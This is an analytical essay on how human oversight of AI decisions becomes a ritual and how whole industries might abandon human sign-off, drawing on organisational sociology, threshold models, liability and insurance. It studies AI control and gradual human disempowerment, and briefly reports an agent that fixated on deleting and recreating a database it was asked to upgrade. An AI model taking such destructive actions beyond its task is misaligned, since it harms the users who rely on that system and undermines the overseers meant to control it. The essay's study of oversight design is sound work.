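An organization can often predict with simple arithmetic that its oversight will be a ritual. Suppose an AI system decides 400 cases a day and one person reviews them. In a seven-hour day, the reviewer has 63 seconds per case. If a proper check takes six minutes, the reviewer can do only 70 of the 400. Checking all of them properly would take 40 hours of work a day, or six reviewers.

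To compare the options, suppose also that the AI makes eight mistakes a day, half of them in the 70 cases that look riskiest. Suppose a proper check catches 80% of the mistakes it covers and a 63-second check catches 10%. All of these figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Cases that get a proper check | Mistakes caught per day (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 63 seconds on every case | 0 | 0.8 |
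| One reviewer, six minutes on 70 random cases | 70 | 1.1 |
| One reviewer, six minutes on the 70 riskiest cases | 70 | 3.2 |
| Six reviewers, six minutes on every case | 400 | 6.4 |

A single reviewer who concentrates on the riskiest cases catches four times as many mistakes as one who looks at every case. But this breaks a policy that a person must review every decision, while the 63-second arrangement complies with it. A manager who fears an inspection more than a mistake will therefore choose the arrangement that catches the fewest mistakes. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* describes a similar argument by Wijen (2014), who expects strict compliance with rigid rules to hinder the rules' aim in fields where it's hard to see what works.

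### Who takes the blame

If one of the 330 unchecked cases goes badly wrong, the record will show the reviewer's name. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system and the organization behind it, because the blame falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Accounts of both focused more on the operators' errors than on the automated systems they were working with.

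This helps explain why rituals last. The supplier can point out that its instructions required human review, and the manager can point to the reviewer's signature. Neither has much reason to ask whether 63 seconds was enough. Reviewers do, but they are usually the least able to change their workload. Some might protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful, which would replace the AI's mistakes with different ones.

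Elish's argument still allows organizations to hold reviewers responsible for some mistakes. Responsibility should depend on whether the reviewer could realistically have caught the mistake. A radiologist who has enough time, ignores an obvious bleed and signs the reading deserves some blame.

### Could more rules mean less control?

Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, argues that regulation can do worse than produce rituals and can actually reduce an organization's control over its AI. He describes four ways this could happen:

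- Responsibility spreads across compliance, legal, ethics, security and audit teams until nobody clearly has the authority to decide.
- Managers set up visible bodies, such as ethics committees, that can't veto anything.
- The organization relies more on outside suppliers, who control the system while the organization remains accountable for it.
- People with overlapping duties hesitate to act in an emergency because they fear liability or aren't sure whose decision it is.

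Suppose a bank's lending software starts refusing good applicants. Before the new rules, the head of lending could have switched it off in an hour. Now she may have to consult four departments and a supplier first.

The hypothesis is untested. Frimpong presents no data and describes his six propositions as exploratory. Any test will have to deal with a confounder, since regulators pay most attention to complex, high-stakes systems, which are also the hardest to control. Heavily regulated organizations could therefore have less control over their AI even if regulation helped. A simpler explanation for dependence on suppliers is that most organizations can't build their own models.

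A better test would measure how long organizations take to stop a faulty system before and after a rule applies to them, and compare the change with that at similar organizations the rule doesn't cover. The result would probably depend on the rule. California's law on insurers gives a particular kind of professional the sole power to refuse care, which concentrates authority. A rule that requires only a governance framework is more likely to produce committees. Frimpong says he isn't arguing against regulation, only against assuming that it ensures control.

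### Rituals that became real

People hired to perform a ritual sometimes take it seriously. Edelman found that staff in the equal-opportunity offices of US employers tried to fulfil their mandate even if their employers had meant it to be symbolic.

András Tilcsik (2010) followed the process inside a post-communist government agency that had adopted a formal policy for allocating its budget but largely ignored it. To keep up appearances, the agency recruited people who understood the new methods. These recruits believed in the methods, and as they grew in number and influence, the agency began to do what its policy described. This is a single case, but it suggests that whom an organization hires for a symbolic job matters, as does whether they stay long enough to gain power.

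It also suggests why this may happen less often with AI. The staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed at technology companies often believed in their work, but product teams could overrule them and several lost their jobs. Licensed professionals are better placed to resist. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* cites a study by Turco (2012) in which employees refused to take part in decoupling that strayed too far from their professional role.

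Making a ritual real can also be painful. Tim Hallett (2010) studied an American primary school where teachers had long worked with considerable autonomy despite official accountability rules. When a new principal began to enforce those rules in the classroom, teachers lost routines that had helped them make sense of their work, and many came to oppose her. If a hospital suddenly required radiologists to justify every reading they accept from an AI tool, they might react similarly, even those who support oversight in principle.

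Rituals can also let problems grow. MacLean and Behnam (2010), described in the same handbook chapter, studied a company whose compliance programme had no connection to how its staff sold products. The programme made the company look legitimate while bad sales practices spread, until outsiders noticed and the company lost its legitimacy. A reviewer who never rejects anything could similarly reassure managers who would otherwise look more closely at an AI system.

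Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) provide the most useful evidence on what makes formal programmes work. They combined federal data on the workforces of 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of each workplace's diversity programmes. Training and evaluations aimed at reducing managers' bias did the least to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Mentoring and networking had modest effects. Making someone responsible for diversity, for example by appointing a diversity manager or a task force, led to the broadest gains and made the other programmes work better.

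Leaders may appoint a diversity manager when they begin to care about the problem, so their new concern could explain some of the gain. Still, the finding that responsibility made training more effective matters for AI because the EU's rules and many company policies rely heavily on training reviewers. It suggests that training will do little unless someone is responsible for whether the oversight works.

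### Signs of real oversight

Real oversight leaves traces that a written policy doesn't. The most obvious is the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change, but it's easy to misread. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects by mistake, then:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

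Suppose reviewers never override a correct output. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes of a tool that is wrong 2% of the time will override 1.6% of its outputs. A careless reviewer who catches 20% of the mistakes of a tool that is wrong 8% of the time will also override 1.6%. A rate of exactly zero over thousands of cases is suspicious, but otherwise the override rate can't show whether the reviewer is doing a good job.

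Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the AI's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. If a hospital planted 50 wrong readings over several months and the radiologist caught 10, it could directly estimate c at about 20%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the hospital has to remove any that slip through before they affect a patient. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend watching for an override rate that falls as the work gets harder, which suggests fatigue more than a better tool.

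Time per case is the second sign. A very short average rules out real review, but a long one is weak evidence of it, since a reviewer can leave a case open without working on it. It is more informative to check whether reviewers spend longer on difficult cases and whether they open the evidence, such as the original scan. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge staff performance, and that people learn to satisfy whatever measure they are judged by. Organizations could reduce both problems by using the figures to set workloads instead of ranking reviewers.

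Reviewers also need the power to stop the system, and an organization chart can't prove that they have it. An inspector could ask when someone last used that power, how long the system took to stop and what happened to the person afterwards. If nobody has ever used it, the organization can run a drill, as it would for a fire.

Finally, someone has to be responsible for the result. Making the reviewer who handles 400 cases a day responsible would only create a moral crumple zone. The responsible person should be a manager who can hire more reviewers, reduce the number of cases or switch the system off, and whose bonus doesn't depend on how many cases the system handles. This fits the findings of Kalev and colleagues, and it lets a regulator question someone who could have prevented the problem.

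An organization with all four signs has probably closed the gap between policy and practice. It may still have a gap between means and ends, because a diligent reviewer can reject good outputs as well as bad ones. To find out, it could send a random half of its low-risk cases to a reviewer, let the AI decide the rest alone, and compare the results. If the reviewed cases turned out no better, the reviewer's time would be more useful on riskier cases.

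## Could human oversight unravel across a whole field, and what would stop it?

A company has a good reason to stop reviewing cases if it compares reviewed cases with unreviewed ones and finds no difference, but it may not have one if it stops because its competitors have. If enough companies copied their competitors, a field could lose human oversight without anyone having shown that it was useless. Sociologists call the loss of a settled practice deinstitutionalization. They have studied it much less than the spread of practices, and their best cases, lifetime jobs and stock analysts, are only analogies for AI.

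### Why organizations abandon settled practices

Christine Oliver's *The Antecedents of Deinstitutionalization* (1992) names three pressures that make practices die out. Functional pressure arises when a practice seems to take more resources than it is worth. Political pressure arises when its defenders lose power or its opponents gain it. Social pressure arises when the shared understanding behind it breaks up, for example through staff turnover, a merger or a change in the law.

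All three could affect the hospital that requires a radiologist to sign every AI reading. As the tool improves, the radiologist catches fewer bleeds that it missed, but waiting for the signature still delays the report. A finance director who wants shorter waiting times may gain influence over the head of radiology. And younger doctors who trained with the tool may not regard an unsigned reading as malpractice.

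Aksom (2021), in *Deinstitutionalization revisited*, argues that Oliver's account applies only to practices that are popular but not taken for granted. If people truly take a practice for granted, they don't weigh its costs, so poor results can't discredit it. This is hard to test, because whenever a practice is abandoned, one can say that people never really took it for granted, but the distinction is still useful. Managers openly debate what it costs to have a person approve AI outputs, so by Aksom's argument they could easily drop the practice. The expectation that a doctor diagnoses patients is much older and should be harder to dislodge.

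### Jobs for life in Japan

For decades, large Japanese firms made an unwritten promise that regular employees hired straight from school or university could stay until retirement, usually in their mid-fifties. Ahmadjian and Robinson (2001), in *Downsizing and the Deinstitutionalization of Permanent Employment in Japan*, followed 1,638 listed firms through the economic slump of the 1990s to study how firms gave up this promise. They counted a firm as downsizing in any year its workforce shrank by at least 5%. The share of firms downsizing rose from 5.9% in 1990 to 24% in 1997, and by then more than half had downsized at least once.

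Low profits and weak sales growth made firms more likely to downsize, which fits Oliver's functional pressure. But large, old and high-paying firms held out longer, as did firms that graduates had often ranked among the most attractive employers, because they had more to lose. In 1993 the electronics maker Pioneer told 35 senior employees to choose between retirement and dismissal. Newspapers treated this as the beginning of the end for lifetime jobs, and Pioneer withdrew the plan within weeks, reportedly because of bad publicity and union pressure. A few years later, similar announcements by other firms drew no comment.

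As downsizing spread, a firm's size, age, reputation and wages did less to keep it from cutting jobs. Ahmadjian and Robinson call this "safety in numbers", since a firm attracts less blame for breaking a promise after many others have done so. Downsizing remained closely tied to poor results, which counts against another explanation they considered, that it had become respectable, as management fashions do. In that case, healthy firms should have started downsizing too.

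This evidence has the same weakness as the peer coefficient in a hazard model, because in a given year nearly every firm faced the same share of other firms that had downsized. Ahmadjian and Robinson adjusted for economic growth and a steady time trend, which wouldn't remove the effect of a sudden shock. The better evidence is that downsizing rose most steeply among the firms with the most to lose. This result held after they allowed for large firms' ability to sit through more years of losses, which counts against the explanation that large firms had run out of gentler ways to save money. For cuts of 10% or more, the pattern was statistically clear only for reputation, perhaps because few firms made cuts that deep.

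Permanent employment also survived better than the study's title suggests. The 5% measure includes firms that shrank by hiring fewer graduates or moving staff to affiliates. Kambayashi (2015), in *The Unchanging Face of Japanese Employment*, used labour statistics to argue that the employment practices remained strong. *Race to the Bottom?*, an article on Japanese multinationals, also describes the system as intact, and notes that it covered only about a third of workers even in the 1980s. Many firms evidently broke the promise for some workers but kept it for their core staff. Human oversight could unravel in the same partial way, with managers no longer reviewing routine AI outputs but still requiring a person to decide serious cases.

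In Japan the most prestigious firms were the last to downsize, but in software some of the most admired companies were the first to drop human review. Ahmadjian and Robinson point to a similar contrast with the United States, where large firms were more likely than small ones to downsize because they were more visible and wanted to please shareholders, who approved. Visibility therefore makes a firm cautious or bold depending on who is watching. A famous teaching hospital answers to patients, inspectors and the press, while an AI company is watched by investors and engineers who tend to admire automation. If oversight of medical AI starts to unravel, it will probably do so first at small clinics or online health start-ups.

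Outsiders can also speed up the process. In Japan, firms with more foreign shareholders downsized sooner, and American investment banks praised companies that announced cuts. Similarly, a hospital group might drop human review sooner if its new owners came from the technology industry and saw nothing improper in a scan that no doctor had signed.

### Regret after copying

Organizations may also abandon a practice because they adopted it by copying others. In *Fool's Gold* (2001), Hayagreeva Rao, Henrich Greve and Gerald Davis studied stock analysts, who choose which companies to cover and publish forecasts of their profits. Analysts were more likely to start covering a company if other analysts had recently done so. Those who followed their peers tended to overestimate the company's future profits and were more likely to drop it later.

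A bank that hired people to review its AI because its rivals had them may likewise be disappointed and let them go. A bank that copied a rival's decision to remove its reviewers may also be disappointed and hire them back, but this is less likely. Analysts learn that they were wrong when a company publishes its results. A bank sees what its reviewers cost every month, but once they are gone it may never find out which mistakes they would have caught.

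### When one firm decides for a hundred

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, explained how small differences between groups can produce very different outcomes. His main example was a riot, in which each person joins once enough others have, and people differ in how many is enough. The same reasoning applies to firms that hesitate to be the first to drop human sign-off, since they too have different thresholds.

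Let r be the share of firms that have dropped sign-off, and F(r) the share of firms whose threshold is at or below r. In each round, every firm whose threshold has been reached drops sign-off, so:

r in the next round = F(r)

The process comes to rest when r = F(r), because no remaining firm has reached its threshold.

Suppose 100 firms will each drop human sign-off once a certain share of the field has done so, and their thresholds are 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%. The firm at 0% drops it first. That makes 1%, which is enough for the second firm, and those two are enough for the third. Eventually all 100 firms drop sign-off, although half of them wanted at least 50 others to go first.

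If a law requires only the firm at 3% to keep sign-off, the firms at 0%, 1% and 2% still drop it, but the firm at 4% drops it only after four others have. The process stops there, and 97 firms keep sign-off. If the law instead binds the 40 firms with the highest thresholds, the other 60 all drop it, so only 40 keep sign-off even though the law covers far more firms.

This trick works only when thresholds are evenly spaced, so regulators should not rely on it. With exactly one firm at each step, removing any firm stops the process there. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, call such even spacing empirically implausible. If thresholds follow a bell curve, several firms have nearly the same threshold, so one can stand in for another. The table compares the evenly spaced firms with 100 firms whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 20%,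 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 12 points.

| Firms that the law binds | Firms that drop sign-off, even spacing | Firms that drop sign-off, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | About 100 |
| One firm with a threshold of about 3% | 3 | About 99 |
| The 40 firms with the highest thresholds | 60 | About 60 |

On the bell curve, a law would have to bind about five of the most eager firms to stop the process near its start. The other 95 would then keep sign-off without being legally required to.

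When firms' thresholds follow a bell curve, the outcome is less sensitive to a single firm, but a small shift across the whole field can still lead nearly all firms to drop sign-off. Granovetter modeled a crowd of 100 people with an average riot threshold of 25% and slowly widened the spread of thresholds. The number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed about 12.2 points. A small change in the average can have the same effect. With a standard deviation of 12 points, about 4% of firms drop sign-off if the average threshold is 25%, and nearly all do if it is 24%. A slightly cheaper or better AI tool could lower the average that much, and observers would probably look for a much bigger explanation.

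Firms don't follow their thresholds exactly either. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups of 100 people close to Granovetter's tipping point. Only about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation when people followed their thresholds exactly, but virtually all did when people acted against their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, because a few people who joined early by mistake filled the gaps between thresholds. In groups of ten, the outcome remained hard to predict. If firms behave similarly, a gap in thresholds is unlikely to protect oversight for long in a field of thousands of software companies, but the outcome among a country's six large insurers would be hard to predict.

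Firms also pay more attention to some peers than to others. Granovetter gives the example of a person whose threshold for joining a riot is 50% of the crowd. If 48 of 100 people are rioting, the person would normally stay out. But if 15 of those 48 are among the person's 20 friends in the crowd, and each friend counts double, the person perceives 63 rioters in a crowd of 120, or 52.5%, and joins in. A manager whose closest business partners have dropped sign-off could similarly drop it while most of the field still has it.

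The model also shows why a stable practice isn't proof of support for it. Suppose each region has 100 hospitals, drawn at random from a country with evenly spread thresholds. In Granovetter's model, no hospital would be willing to drop sign-off first in 37% of regions, and in another 14% a single hospital would drop it and nobody would follow. Many more hospitals could drop it in the other regions, even though managers in all the regions hold the same views on average. A survey showing that nearly every hospital in a region keeps sign-off would therefore reveal little about how long the practice will last.

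Nobody has measured the model's thresholds for human oversight. Its basic version assumes that firms can all see what the others have done and never reverse course, but Klarna partly went back to using people. The model is best used to work out what kinds of pressure could tip a field, not to predict when one would tip.

### What lowers the thresholds

Cost is the most obvious pressure. Let w be the cost of reviewing one case, e the share of AI outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and L the firm's loss from each mistake that gets through. Review saves the firm money only if:

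w < e × c × L

Suppose a review costs $2, the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the reviewer catches half of the mistakes. Review saves the firm money only if each mistake costs it more than $400. If a mistake costs the customer $1,000 but the firm has to pay only $300 of that, the firm saves money by dropping review, even though each $2 review prevents $5 of harm on average.

Competition can make human review less common even if no manager copies another. Suppose firms that review AI outputs and firms that don't each have half of a market's sales, and the firms without review grow 10% a year faster because they charge less. They will have about 62% of sales after five years and about 72% after ten, even if no firm changes its policy. This effect is strongest where customers compare prices and can't see mistakes. It is weak in hospitals and nearly absent in government agencies, where budget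 cuts are a more likely reason for review to decline.

Public statements by prominent companies can lower organizations' thresholds for dropping review by making it respectable to do so. In June 2026, headlines reported that Amazon considered human-in-the-loop oversight a failure. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, published by a local news site, traces the claim to an interview that Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, gave to the technology news site The Register. His words were milder than the headlines. He said that having a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard" because people aren't consistent, and that someone who has to approve an agent's actions repeatedly will do a good job at first, then an okay one, and soon a poor one.

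Brandwine compared this to an emergency ward where alarms keep sounding for no reason, until staff stop responding and a patient dies. The comparison fits what experiments and approval logs show about reviewers who see mostly correct outputs. Hembree adds that Amazon has a commercial interest, since customers can run far more AI agents on its cloud service if nobody has to approve each action. That interest is a reason to look for evidence from someone who doesn't sell AI agents, though it doesn't make Brandwine wrong.

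Hembree also cites Google, Microsoft and IBM, and thinks it is no coincidence that four such large companies reached the same position in the same month. But Hembree dates the Google statement to April, and the positions differ. A Google Cloud executive described cyber defence led by AI and overseen by people. IBM called for human accountability at every stage of AI development, and warned that merely putting a person in the loop amounts to "liability laundering". A manager who reads only that the big technology companies have given up on human review could take a call for more human responsibility as permission to reduce it. In August, TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reported a similar message from the Black Hat security conference. Some organizations already act on it. StrongDM, for example, bans human code review. But VentureBeat's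 readers seemed more cautious in August than in July.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation, and that this dependence weakens as AI takes over the work. Any company or state that keeps people in charge may fall behind rivals that don't, so people could gradually lose influence without any AI system trying to seize power. A loss of influence in the economy could also spread to government, for example if companies that profit from automation use the money to influence politics.

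This argument explains how every manager in a field could want people to have the final say and still give that up, if each fears that keeping it would put them alone at a disadvantage. But the argument is theoretical, and selection is slow or weak in many of the fields where oversight matters most. A law that binds every competitor also removes the disadvantage of keeping people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that voters' power over governments may weaken too, once states depend less on citizens' labour and taxes. So the disagreement is largely about whether governments will act while voters still have that power.

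### What holds firms back

Liability raises L, the firm's own loss from a mistake. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline was liable even though no employee had reviewed the chatbot's answer. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, much less than a reviewer would cost, so liability keeps firms from dropping human review mainly where mistakes cause large losses or many people can sue.

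If a whole field drops human review, a firm might argue in court that it did what everyone else did. Courts often treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they don't have to accept it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few other tugs carried radios, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. The same reasoning could apply to an industry that abandons one too quickly. In medical cases, however, American courts have traditionally deferred more to doctors' customary practice, so a hospital could become safer from lawsuits as other hospitals dropped human sign-off.

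Insurers can change the financial incentives for human review at many firms at once. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability cover. A firm whose insurer adopts such a clause has to bear those losses itself, which gives it more reason to review AI decisions but doesn't require it to. An insurer could encourage review more directly by charging less for cover when a qualified person reviews serious decisions. But if it later changed those terms, every firm it covers might drop review in the same year.

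As with SOC 2 reports, auditors can slow a firm that is dropping human review by asking what replaced the reviewer, but they are unlikely to insist on a human reviewer. Contracts can be stricter. A hospital group that buys scan readings from 30 suppliers can require all of them to have a radiologist check each positive result, including young suppliers that would otherwise drop the check first. This resembles binding the firms most eager to drop oversight in the threshold model, and the buyer doesn't need to know which firms those are.

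Those eager firms are often the hardest to influence by other means. A start-up with little money has little to lose from a lawsuit and no long-standing reputation to protect. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would pay for the start-up's mistakes and could refuse to cover it without adequate checks.

A visible failure can shut down one firm while the rest of the field carries on. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it found that the company had withheld information about the accident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept operating its driverless cars and expanded to more cities. Its passengers and regulators apparently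 saw the accident as evidence about Cruise rather than about driverless cars in general, and they may well have been right.

Concern for reputation deters firms less as more of them drop human review, as the Pioneer case suggests. The first hospital to let AI clear scans alone would probably make the news if a patient died, while the fiftieth might not. Legal duties don't weaken in this way, although governments can postpone them, as the EU has done with its rules on high-risk AI. Any law meant to replace reputational pressure therefore has to be in place before dropping review becomes common.

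### When dropping approval is an improvement

Some of what looks like unravelling may be progress. If the AI in the earlier example improves until it is wrong in only 0.2% of cases, a $2 review prevents $1 of harm on average. The firm could protect its customers better by spending the money on other checks, such as automated tests, limits on what the AI can do and ways to undo its mistakes. Brandwine describes an agent that is asked to upgrade a database and becomes fixed on deleting and recreating it. He reports that explaining to the agent why this would cause an outage worked much better than forbidding it. A tired employee approving hundreds of actions a day might have let the deletion through.

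Brandwine calls his alternative "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs show which employee it acted for, and that employee remains responsible for the result. Amazon combines this with narrow permissions, automated limits and full records. The arrangement addresses a real objection to approval, that a signature shows little about who made a decision. Hembree gives no figures on how often it prevents failures, so the design is plausible but not yet proven.

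Making one employee responsible for 50 agents could create a new moral crumple zone, because the employee can't follow what each agent does. To avoid this, the company would have to let employees limit how many agents they oversee and what those agents may do, and accept the delay when an employee stops one.

The calculation also leaves out what reviewers do besides catching mistakes, such as objecting to unlawful instructions and staying skilled enough to notice when the tool begins to fail. A firm that counts only caught mistakes will therefore undervalue its reviewers, though this doesn't justify having them check every case.

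Most firms that drop approval won't have built the replacement that StrongDM or Anthropic built. A firm can end a review with one decision and save money immediately, but good tests take months to build and cost money up front. It is safer to run the new checks alongside the reviewers, compare what each catches, and only then reduce review, though firms under pressure from cheaper rivals have the least time to do this.

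A mistaken decision can also be hard to undo. In Ahmadjian and Robinson's study, firms that had downsized once were more likely to do so again. The hiring freezes also left firms without a generation of employees, which the researchers expected to cause a shortage of middle managers years later. A hospital that stops training radiologists to check AI readings might similarly notice the loss only when its senior radiologists retired.
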